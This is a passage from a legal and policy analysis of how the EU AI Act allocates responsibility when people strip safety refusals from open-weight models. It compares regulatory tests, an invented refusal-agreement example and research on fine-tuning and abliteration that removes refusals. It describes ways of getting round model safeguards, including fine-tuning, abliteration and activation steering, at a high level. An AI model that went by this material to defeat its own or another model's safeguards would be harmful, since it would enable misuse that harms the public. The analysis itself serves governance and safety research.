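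The test leaves much to judgement. Hacker and Holweg give no score at which a risk becomes major. They would also excuse a modification that reduces several risks and worsens only one, if the improvements matter most for the intended purpose. This exception is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. Someone who removes a model's safeguards for security research could name research as the purpose and play down everything else. A regulator could repeat the scan and reject that answer, but the modifier would find out only afterwards.

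Hacker and Holweg also describe a way to become a provider without modifying a model. By analogy with the rule for high-risk systems, a company that puts its own name on someone else's general-purpose model would become its provider. They add that using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" avoids this, so it would rarely matter for people who publish stripped models under such names.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

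A regulator could get firmer evidence than a scan provides by testing the original and the derivative side by side. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) explain how in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

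Their preferred method compares *capability profiles*. Testers estimate each model's level in four cognitive domains from its performance on tasks of increasing difficulty, then add up the absolute differences between the two models to get a single distance. The authors choose this sum partly because it suits models that people modify repeatedly. If two successive changes affect different capabilities, or push the same ones in the same direction, their distances add up to the total distance. The authors also consider using the largest difference in any one domain, which would pick out a single big change but does not add up in this way.

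The other direct method compares the models' *answers item by item*. Two models can have the same overall score and still get different questions right. For this comparison, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability, averaged over all questions, that both models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and −1 means perfect disagreement. The measure is less informative if testers can see only a model's final answers and not the probabilities it assigns to each option.

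The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer capability profiles, since general-purpose models are defined by their wide range of tasks. But they also note that testers can choose questions to look for changes in a particular domain. This is valuable when testing stripped models.

### An invented example

Suppose a chat model scores 4.1, 3.8, 3.5 and 4.0 in the four domains and refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests. One person strips its safeguards, and another fine-tunes it on medical texts. For simplicity, assume each derivative refuses only requests that the original also refused.

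| Measure | Stripped model | Medical fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Capability profile | 4.1, 3.7, 3.5, 3.9 | 4.1, 3.8, 3.8, 4.2 |
| Distance from the original's profile | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 4 | 93 |
| CAPA with the original on those requests | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The medical model's capability profile has changed more than twice as much as the stripped model's. A regulator who set the threshold at 0.4 would treat whoever fine-tuned the medical model as a provider, but not the person who removed the safeguards.

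The refusal test reverses the order. The stripped model and the original both refuse 4 requests and both answer another 4, so they agree on 8 out of 100, an observed agreement of 0.08. If refusing counts as the correct answer, expected agreement is 0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0768. CAPA is then 0.0032 / 0.9232, or about 0.003, which means that on harmful requests the two models agree about as often as unrelated models with the same refusal rates would.

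On an ordinary knowledge test, the same pair could look almost identical. If the original gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right, the stripped model gets 79 right, and they choose the same option on 96, then expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.79 + (0.20 × 0.21) / 3 = 0.646 and CAPA is about 0.89. Comparing answers item by item therefore detects the stripping only if the questions include harmful requests.

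Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this limit, writing that a system may keep its capabilities while "its propensities (and hence risk) may have changed". A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave this to future work. Their preferred method would therefore probably miss a model stripped of its safeguards, and the extension that would detect one doesn't exist yet.

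They also consider cheaper *proxy metrics* that describe the alteration itself:

- its monetary cost and the compute it used;
- the amount and variety of data;
- its strength, such as the size of the weight update or the number of parameters changed.

Compute is one of several proxies, and it doesn't suit every kind of change. For quantisation, the study lists only the strength of the alteration as a usable metric. It also notes that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. The same amount of compute can therefore produce a small addition or a large removal, which is a problem for any single compute threshold.

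Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing which proxies work by applying one kind of alteration at different strengths to several models, for example by storing the weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits. Researchers would then check whether the strength predicts the change in capability profile. Researchers could run the same experiment with abliteration, but they would also have to measure refusals. Otherwise the proxy would predict only abliteration's small effect on capability.

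The study sets no threshold for any of these methods, because its authors consider that a policy choice and lack data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold. The Commission can therefore use the study to show that a model's behaviour has changed, but not to decide how much change is significant.

Both proposals also define what counts as modifying the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude prompts, added tools and steering, in which someone adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. Someone could therefore suppress refusals by steering without creating a modified model, because the weight file would stay the same. Hacker and Holweg would, in exceptional cases, treat even a system prompt as a substantial modification if it introduced a major risk, for example by instructing the model to produce hate speech.

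### The burden on ordinary fine-tuners

The main objection to a risk-based reading is legal uncertainty. A company can use a few published figures to calculate how much compute its modification used relative to the original model's training, but it cannot look up whether a change in risk is "significant" or "major". The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises that the "vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. If provider status depended on a risk assessment, a company could follow the compute rule carefully and still learn from an investigation that it had been a provider.

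Testing also costs money. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that determining whether behaviour has changed significantly "may be moderately burdensome" unless someone finds good proxies. Testing refusals alone is cheap, though. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on 288 harmful requests, at 250 tokens per request and answer, takes about 10^16 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute for fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, not counting the judging of the answers. This shows whether the model still refuses, but finding out how much harm its help could do takes much more expensive tests of dangerous capabilities.

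A more serious difficulty is that people often weaken safeguards without meaning to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For one model, it rose from 24.3% to as much as 91.7%. General instruction data, including coding data, caused most of the weakening. Training on school maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact.

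Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tune with three random seeds, numbers that determine, for example, the order of the training examples. Runs of the same model on the same dataset differed by up to 26 points. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not. If the Commission set its threshold there, two companies could do the same fine-tuning and only one would become a provider.

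Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can remove a model's safeguards. Models that had given almost no unsafe answers then gave them to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Selecting the training data carefully did not prevent this, because the examples that conflicted least with the safety training did about as much damage as random examples or those that conflicted most. A company could therefore check every example it uses and still end up with a model that has lost its safeguards.

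The evidence on whether fine-tuning for narrow tasks weakens safeguards is mixed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, still refused harmful requests after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on the same dataset made it substantially less safe. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the conflicting results. A fine-tuner cannot predict the outcome from the model and dataset alone.

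Supporters of the risk-based reading can answer that accidental damage is often repairable. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. A fixed opening in the style of a refusal halved the rate of unsafe answers without further training. In the *RefusalGuard* experiments, a training method designed to protect refusals preserved them much better and still gave competitive results on the maths problems. Cao and colleagues found that internal signals still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 models. This suggests that repair can be easy because the models keep that distinction even when their tendency to refuse is lost. Guo and colleagues also tested two general training techniques that limited the early damage, but the protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew.

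A rule that gave fine-tuners a chance to test and repair their models before publication would be fairer than one that made them providers whenever their models lost any refusals. The Commission could also limit the rule to deliberate removal, which would fit the Blue Guide's phrase "aiming to modify". Ordinary fine-tuners would then know whether the rule applied to them, and many people who strip safeguards from models advertise it. But a model can be just as dangerous when it loses its safeguards by accident. A modifier could also fine-tune on harmless data, knowing that the model would probably stop refusing harmful requests, and then deny having intended this.

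The number of people affected also depends on which risks count. Under the Guidelines, only a change in *systemic* risk matters, and that risk is specific to models with high-impact capabilities. Cao and colleagues tested models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and most fine-tunes of models that size would probably not meet a test for systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg's test is wider and accounts for most of the burden on fine-tuners, because a change in any relevant risk can bring the ordinary duties.

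### What the new provider would owe

Suppose the Commission or a court accepts that stripping a model can make the modifier a provider. Applied to an abliterated model, the duties would look like this:

| Duty | What it would mean for an abliterated model | Applies if the original is |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A description of the edit and any test results, for authorities on request | Any general-purpose model* |
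| Information for companies building on the model | A note on the model's changed behaviour and limits | Any general-purpose model* |
| Copyright policy | A policy covering the prompts used for the edit | Any general-purpose model |
| Public training summary | A summary of those prompts, if they count as training content | Any general-purpose model |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Tests of what the model does now that it rarely refuses | A systemic-risk model |
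| Risk assessment and mitigation | Measures against the systemic risks of the stripped model | A systemic-risk model |
| Incident reporting and cybersecurity | Tracking of serious incidents and protection of the weights | A systemic-risk model |

*The open-source exemptions can remove these two duties if the original is not a systemic-risk model.

If the original is a model without systemic risk, the new provider would have to document the change but not take any safety measures. It could therefore record that the model no longer refuses requests and leave the weights online. The documentation could still be of some use to companies choosing a model, because they would learn what the new provider had removed, but so would people looking for a model without safeguards.

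Under the Guidelines' wording, removing safeguards from a model without systemic risk may not count as a significant change. The model's generality and capabilities stay roughly the same, and its systemic risk does not change unless the removal somehow moves it into the systemic-risk class. To impose the provider's paperwork anyway, a regulator would need to adopt Hacker and Holweg's broader view that other risks count. They also want anyone who becomes a provider in this way to count as a manufacturer in product liability law.

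If the original model poses systemic risk, treating the modifier as a provider would have much greater consequences, because one person with a rented chip could have the safety duties of a leading AI company. Hacker and Holweg want to reduce such burdens by dividing the testing. The original provider would test and document the original model under standard conditions, and the modifier would test the changed model in its intended context. Running both versions on the same tests would show which problems came from the modification. Hacker and Holweg also propose simpler compliance options for small companies.

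The new provider could argue that the model no longer belongs in the systemic-risk class because it is no longer among the most advanced. The European Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level and expects that level to rise as models improve. A modifier who removes the safeguards from an old systemic-risk model might therefore have a good case, but would have to supply the evidence. Hacker and Holweg object that a model does not become less risky because a better one appears, and they favour a fairly stable level. How this disagreement is resolved could determine whether anyone owes safety duties for stripped versions of ageing open-weight models.

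If the stripped model still counts as a systemic-risk model, the duty to mitigate is hard to reconcile with publishing it. Article 55 does not specifically require refusal training, so the modifier could instead keep the weights private and offer the model through a service with filters, or give access only to vetted researchers. Those measures no longer work once anyone can download the weights, and the modifier has removed the main safeguard that would have remained in the downloaded model. The risk-based reading would therefore come close to banning the open publication of stripped systemic-risk models, even though the Act contains no such ban.

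## The view that the original provider remains responsible

The rules for general-purpose models impose duties only on providers. If someone who strips a model of its safeguards does not become its provider, the only provider is the company that released the original. On this view, that company must deal with the consequences of the stripping, even though it did not make the change and may never learn of it.

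Orrick argued in September 2025 that there is an "implicit suggestion" that the original provider remains responsible for a modified model when the modification is too small to create a new one. It reasoned that the Guidelines do not specify who must ensure compliance in that case. If nobody does, the documentation may no longer match the model people use, even though fine-tuning on new data can introduce different biases and risks. CMS comes close to this position, writing that a company that does only modest fine-tuning has no model duties "beyond those borne by the original GPAI model provider". But that could mean only that the original provider keeps the duties it already had.

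### Responsibility for the derivative or for the release

In the broad version of this view, the original provider is responsible for the derivative and would have to document and assess other people's modified copies. In the narrow version, it is responsible only for its own release, but must take into account that people will modify the model.

The text gives little support to the broad version. Orrick points out that a provider's duties continue throughout a model's lifecycle and that the official documentation templates cover modified and fine-tuned models. Both points could equally refer only to a provider's own updates. The lifecycle rule does not extend to outsiders' changes, since the European Commission adds that "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model". The Act's definition also requires a provider to develop a model and place it on the market, and the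 original provider did neither with the stripped file. A supporter could reply that after an insignificant change the file is legally still the original model, which the original provider did develop and place on the market. That reading is strained when a stranger edited and published the weights, but without it the file has no provider.

The Commission has closed a similar gap elsewhere. If a developer supplies a model outside the Union and another company builds it into a product for the Union market, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly excluded the Union market, the company that built the product becomes the provider. The Commission's stated aim is for all general-purpose models used in the Union to comply with the Act. The same aim could justify a rule that every stripped model must have a provider, but the Commission wrote no such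 rule for small modifications.

Orrick makes an exception, which it traces to the Blue Guide, for modified models that the licensee markets under its own name or trademark. Applied generally, the exception would leave few cases under the rule, because people usually publish derivatives under their own account names. It would also make someone a provider after a trivial change, whereas the Guidelines require a significant one. The Guidelines cite the Blue Guide on important changes to a product and on the meaning of placing on the market, but not on names. Orrick suggests that providers write the exception into their licences. Such a clause can settle who bears the costs between the two parties, but it does not change who the provider is under the Act.

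### What the original provider can foresee

The narrow version has a firmer basis. The Commission imposes safety duties on heavy modifiers of systemic-risk models partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" in its own assessment. This implies that the original provider's assessment should cover the changes it can foresee. The Act's definition of systemic risk also supports this reading, since it includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

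Removing a model's refusals is one of the easiest modifications for its developer to foresee. The methods are public and cost little to use, and people routinely apply them to popular open-weight chat models. The developer can also learn how the modified model would behave by testing a version that does not refuse. It would be much harder to predict what the model could do after someone trained it on private laboratory data.

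Foreseeability supports a duty for the original provider to consider safety stripping before release, rather than responsibility for each stripped copy afterwards. The Commission uses foreseeability to explain why a heavy modifier should have duties, but it does not follow that the original provider is solely responsible for every lighter change. Slaughter and May notes that the modifier and the original provider may both need to comply.

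### What the Code of Practice requires

The safety duties in Article 55 do not mention tampering with published weights. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the duties in more detail. Independent experts drew up this voluntary code, which was published in July 2025. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, though following it does not conclusively prove that they comply.

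Under the chapter's glossary, "model" generally covers all versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A signatory therefore cannot assess only the polite chat version that it plans to publish. Several measures then bear on tampering:

1. **Identifying risks.** Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a potential source of systemic risk, along with the release strategy and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.
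2. **Testing capabilities.** Under Appendix 3.2, testers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". Elicitation means technical work to bring out everything a model can do, including by fine-tuning it.
3. **Testing safeguards.** Appendix 3.3 requires tests of how well safeguards work, including against fine-tuning attacks, as far as the decision to accept a risk depends on them.
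4. **Mitigating risks.** Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples of such pressure. Which safeguards are appropriate also depends on how the company releases the model.
5. **Deciding on release.** Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

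Suppose a company finds that its new model gives serious help with biological weapons once its refusals are removed, but almost none while they are in place. If the company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can combine the refusals with filters and account bans, and the remaining risk may be acceptable. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the refusals with minutes of computing, so they barely reduce the risk. The company would therefore have to find a safeguard that survives tampering or keep the weights private. If the model posed an acceptable risk even without refusals, the company could publish the weights, and removing the refusals later would create no danger it had not considered.

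The chapter does not prohibit open release. It mentions withholding the weights "initially" as one possible safeguard, and its security commitments expressly end once a signatory has made the weights public. It also leaves signatories a lot of discretion. Each defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the chapter does not specify how many hours of attack, or how large an attack budget, a safeguard must withstand to be "sufficiently robust". The chapter also does not make signatories responsible for the compliance of outsiders' derivatives.

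After release, signatories must monitor their models. Suggested methods include watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use, and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. Under Measure 9.1, signatories also commit to making it easier for modifiers and users to report serious incidents. The reporting deadlines set out by Samwald and colleagues apply where the model's involvement led to harm "directly or indirectly", which could arguably include harm done with a safety-stripped copy.

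### Which open-weight models are covered

These safety duties apply only to systemic-risk models. In about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. At least four have downloadable weights, and these appear first in the table. The last column is based on the list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as of September 2026.

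| Open-weight model | Provider | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Signed the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Unconfirmed, probably above 10^25 | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
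| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 5.8 × 10^24 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | Yes |

The first four models all date from 2024, so their providers probably have until August 2027 to comply. The providers could also argue that the models are no longer among the most advanced.

The status of the two largest newer models is less certain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. With P as the active parameters, the formula 6 × P × D puts the model above 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, as The Decoder reports, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. That comes to at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and about 34 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. Later training and unpublished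 synthetic data also count, so V4-Pro could be above or below it. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek, training Kimi K3 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many other recent open-weight models are clearly below the threshold, as Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b show. They can still be very capable. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average. Unless the Commission designates such a model, any responsibility its original provider has for a stripped copy concerns only paperwork.

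The European Commission lets companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model choose whether to sign the safety chapter, so being listed as a signatory doesn't prove that a company signed that chapter. Mistral would not have had that choice if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. Non-signatories that provide a systemic-risk model must still meet the duties in Article 55, but must demonstrate compliance in another way. Most of the companies behind the largest open-weight models have therefore not committed to the Code's specific measures on tampering.

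### What a licence can forbid

The original provider can also try to prevent stripping through its licence. For an ordinary general-purpose model, too many restrictions cost it the open-source exemptions. The European Commission's position on common terms is roughly as follows:

| Licence term | Compatible with free and open-source status? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the original developer | Yes |
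| Modifiers must publish derivatives under the same or comparable terms | Yes |
| Users must verify their identity before downloading | Yes, without unfair discrimination |
| Users may not use the model in ways that seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the term is specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory |
| Users may use the model only for research or non-commercial purposes | No |
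| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | No |
| Modifiers may not remove safeguards | Not addressed, probably no |

Some real licences are borderline. The licence of the earlier Kimi K2, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. This is only an attribution requirement, which the Commission allows, but it dislikes duties that depend on scale.

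A licence cannot easily ban safety-stripping because the Commission treats restrictions on use and modification differently. It allows "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage" in dangerous areas, but expects anyone to be able to modify the model "without any payment requirements or other restrictions". A licence could forbid using the model to develop weapons, but a ban on removing the model's refusals would probably disqualify the licence. A provider could argue that such a ban is a safety term, and the Commission has not ruled this out.

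This conflict does not arise for systemic-risk models. Their providers cannot use the exemptions anyway, so they can forbid the removal of safeguards without losing any advantage under the Act.

Enforcing the ban is much harder. Orrick recommends that providers require licensees to report modifications promptly, allow audits, supply documentation and cover any fines that result from their breaches. Those terms work for a business customer that can be identified and has money to pay, but they are of little use against someone who downloads the weights anonymously, edits them and uploads them under a pseudonym. Identity checks help only with the first download, because a free and open-source licence must let the downloader pass the model on.

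### Control after release

The main objection to holding the original provider responsible is that the provider has little control over a model once its weights are public. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may have to withdraw or recall a model whose risk has become unacceptable. It can delete its own upload, but not the copies on other people's machines. A recall request from the Commission would have the same limit.

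The provider may also lack the information it needs. As Orrick points out, the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed. Monitoring public repositories would reveal many stripped models, but not those that people keep private. Even when the provider finds one, it can do little beyond updating its risk assessment, reporting incidents and being more cautious with its next release.

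These objections defeat the broad version of the view, since it would be unfair to make a company document thousands of files that it did not create and cannot change. They weaken the narrow version much less, because the provider has full control until it publishes the weights. Until then, it can test a version without refusals, remove dangerous training data or decide not to publish, and nobody else in the chain is better placed to do so.

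The narrow version does make open release harder. If a provider must assume that people will strip the safeguards from its model, it may never be able to release its most capable models openly, however useful they would be to researchers and small companies. The Act recognises in recital 102 that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. How much harder open release becomes depends on whether developers can build safeguards that withstand tampering.

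As of 2026, efforts to make safeguards hard to remove have had only partial success. Some training methods simulate attacks and train the model to keep refusing despite them. This makes the refusals harder to remove, but often fails against longer fine-tuning or attacks the designers did not anticipate. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data tends to work for longer, because a model cannot provide information it never learned. However, an attacker can still train the model on the missing material or paste it into a prompt. This approach also works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for general skills such as programming, which are useful for ordinary work as well as cyberattacks.

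No known method reliably protects a capable open-weight model from a determined attacker. For now, a provider that takes the Code seriously should rely mainly on what the model cannot do even after tampering, and treat its refusals as protection against casual misuse.

### Sharing responsibility with the modifier

Lawmakers can regulate both the original provider and the modifier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, compares three options for policymakers in the EU and the UK. The paper calls the original developer "upstream" and the modifier "downstream".

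Regulating modifiers directly would let authorities act against whoever made a dangerous change. But modifiers range from individuals to multinational companies, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently derivatives. Compliance costs would burden small companies most, and some modifiers would lack the information about the original model needed to assess the risks.

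Regulating original developers would keep the number of regulated companies small and build on safety work that many of them already do. But it could encourage them to restrict harmless modifications, and a regulator might be unable to act against a modifier who defeated their safeguards. Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company is not allowed to do. The Commission's lifecycle rule prevents this if the subsidiary acts on the parent's behalf.

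Many possible duties for original developers would be impractical for open-weight models. A company cannot monitor fine-tuning on other people's computers or revoke access to a file they already have. It can still test for risky modifications before release and leave a margin for improvements others may make. Williams and colleagues cite research on inexpensive ways to improve a finished model. Most of these methods raised test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A provider that tests only the version it publishes may therefore underestimate how capable others can make it.

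Lawmakers could also leave the rules as they are, clarify how liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This would burden companies least, but liability law takes effect only after harm occurs, and a victim may struggle to prove that a particular developer's carelessness caused it.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and that any rules for original developers require them to consider likely modifications and apply safeguards where feasible. Meanwhile, regulators should monitor harm from modified models and prepare limited duties for modifiers in case those measures are not enough. The proposal is cautious partly because verifiable cases of concrete harm caused by modifiers were "surprisingly scarce" in 2025, which may reflect the difficulty of tracing harm to a modification.

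They also outline who should have those duties. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk was still acceptable or that new safeguards had reduced it.

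Someone who abliterated a systemic-risk model would meet this test regardless of how little compute the edit took. A company whose fine-tune accidentally weakened refusals would meet it only if the company knew or had reason to suspect a serious risk. The test therefore places much less burden on ordinary fine-tuners than a purely risk-based rule would. An anonymous uploader could still ignore the registration duty, and Williams and colleagues accept that enforcement becomes harder as more people are regulated.

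They suggest one possible exemption, where the original developer has shown that its model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The testing that the Code requires before release could provide that evidence. If the original provider had tested its models properly and published only those that passed, no one would need to take on further safety duties when the safeguards were removed.

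## The view that the law should act on uses, products and hosts

Rules for original providers and rules for modifiers both regulate the model itself. A fourth view is that the weights matter less than what people build and do with them. The same stripped model can help a novelist write a violent scene, a researcher test a content filter or a fraudster write to victims. On this view, the law should hold people responsible when they offer or use an AI system, sell a product or host a file, regardless of how much anyone changed the weights.

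EU law already regulates uses, products and hosts to a large extent. The AI Act has rules for AI systems, the Product Liability Directive covers harm from defective products, and the Digital Services Act covers websites that host other people's files. A regulator or court can apply most of these rules without calculating a model's training compute.

### A recruiting tool built on a stripped model

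*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applicants as a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The company therefore takes on a provider's duties because of the tool's purpose, even if it made no technical change to the chat system.

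Now suppose the chat model sometimes refuses to compare candidates, so the company looks for a stripped version. If the company uses somebody else's chat service that runs a stripped model, Article 25(1)(c) applies as before. If it downloads the stripped weights and builds the tool itself, it is the provider under the ordinary definition, because it has developed a high-risk system. This holds even if it uses the tool only on its own applicants, since "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use.

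The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. These requirements don't rule out using a stripped model, but the finished system must comply with them. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, might have to test whether the tool now guesses a candidate's religion or health when a recruiter asks, and add a filter if it does.

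Article 25 also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, and the modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. An unforeseen change counts as substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. CERRE suggests that guidance should cover changes to the model and changes to safeguards, such as replacing guardrails or reconfiguring filters. Replacing a recruiting tool's model with a safety-stripped copy could therefore count as a substantial modification, even if the stripping took very little compute.

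| Situation | Likely position under the rules for AI systems |
|---|---|
| A company builds a CV-ranking tool from stripped weights | It is the provider of a high-risk system |
| A company turns a general chat service into a CV-ranking tool | It becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| A vendor puts a stripped model into its assessed recruiting tool | Probably a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it in the assessment |
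| An employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear |
| HR staff use a general chat assistant to summarise CVs | Unclear |
| Someone publishes stripped weights and nothing else | No provider duties, because the weights are not a system |

Whoever released the weights may still have a smaller duty. Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It is unclear whether someone who uploads weights for anyone to download "supplies" them to a company that later uses them. If so, the company would need a written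 agreement with the uploader, even if it knows only their username.

Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that starts selling a recruiting tool with a safety-stripped model in November 2027 could avoid the duties as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

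### How a provider could avoid the substantial-modification test

CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first conformity assessment, because only unforeseen changes count. A recruiting vendor could cover future replacements of the language model, including versions that refuse less often. It would have to assess those versions honestly at the start, but a vague description might let it make changes that nobody has properly tested.

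A provider could also weaken safeguards gradually. Suppose a tool's filter blocks 95 of 100 improper requests when the vendor has it assessed, and each of ten updates lets through five more. Each update looks minor compared with the previous version, but the final filter blocks only 45. The definition refers to the initial assessment, so an authority could reasonably compare the final version with the assessed one. CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether small updates have together become substantial, but would weigh the benefit of these checks against the extra burden. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping that burden low.

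A bigger gap is that the test needs an assessed system to compare with. General-purpose chatbots have no initial conformity assessment, so removing a chatbot's safeguards is not a substantial modification in this sense. Removing them also doesn't make the chatbot high-risk, because Annex III lists purposes in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and answering dangerous questions in general is not one of them. The high-risk rules therefore work well for the recruiting tool but hardly apply to an ordinary chat service that runs a stripped model.

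### Open-source systems and transparency

Article 2(12) excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. The exclusion does not cover general-purpose models, which have their own, narrower exemptions.

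The exceptions matter for most programs that people would build on a stripped model. A free desktop program that combines stripped weights with a chat window is not high-risk, but people interact with it, so Article 50 can apply. An open-source recruiting tool is high-risk, so it does not benefit from the exclusion.

The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots must tell people they are dealing with an AI, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Providers of generative systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that failing to mark content can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide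 turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties help people recognise AI-generated content but don't limit what a system may generate. The operator of a chatbot built on a safety-stripped model can comply by telling users that the chatbot is an AI and marking its output, even if it answers every dangerous question.

### The ban on nudification systems

The ban on "nudification" systems comes much closer to regulating missing safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

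Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- generating such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Missing safeguards therefore matter in the second case, but they are not enough by themselves to bring a system under the ban on intimate material. The ban does not cover a stripped text model that cannot produce images or audio, even if the model never refuses a request. In the first case, the provider's purpose is enough for the ban to apply. To lawfully offer a system for making intimate images of real people, a provider needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent.

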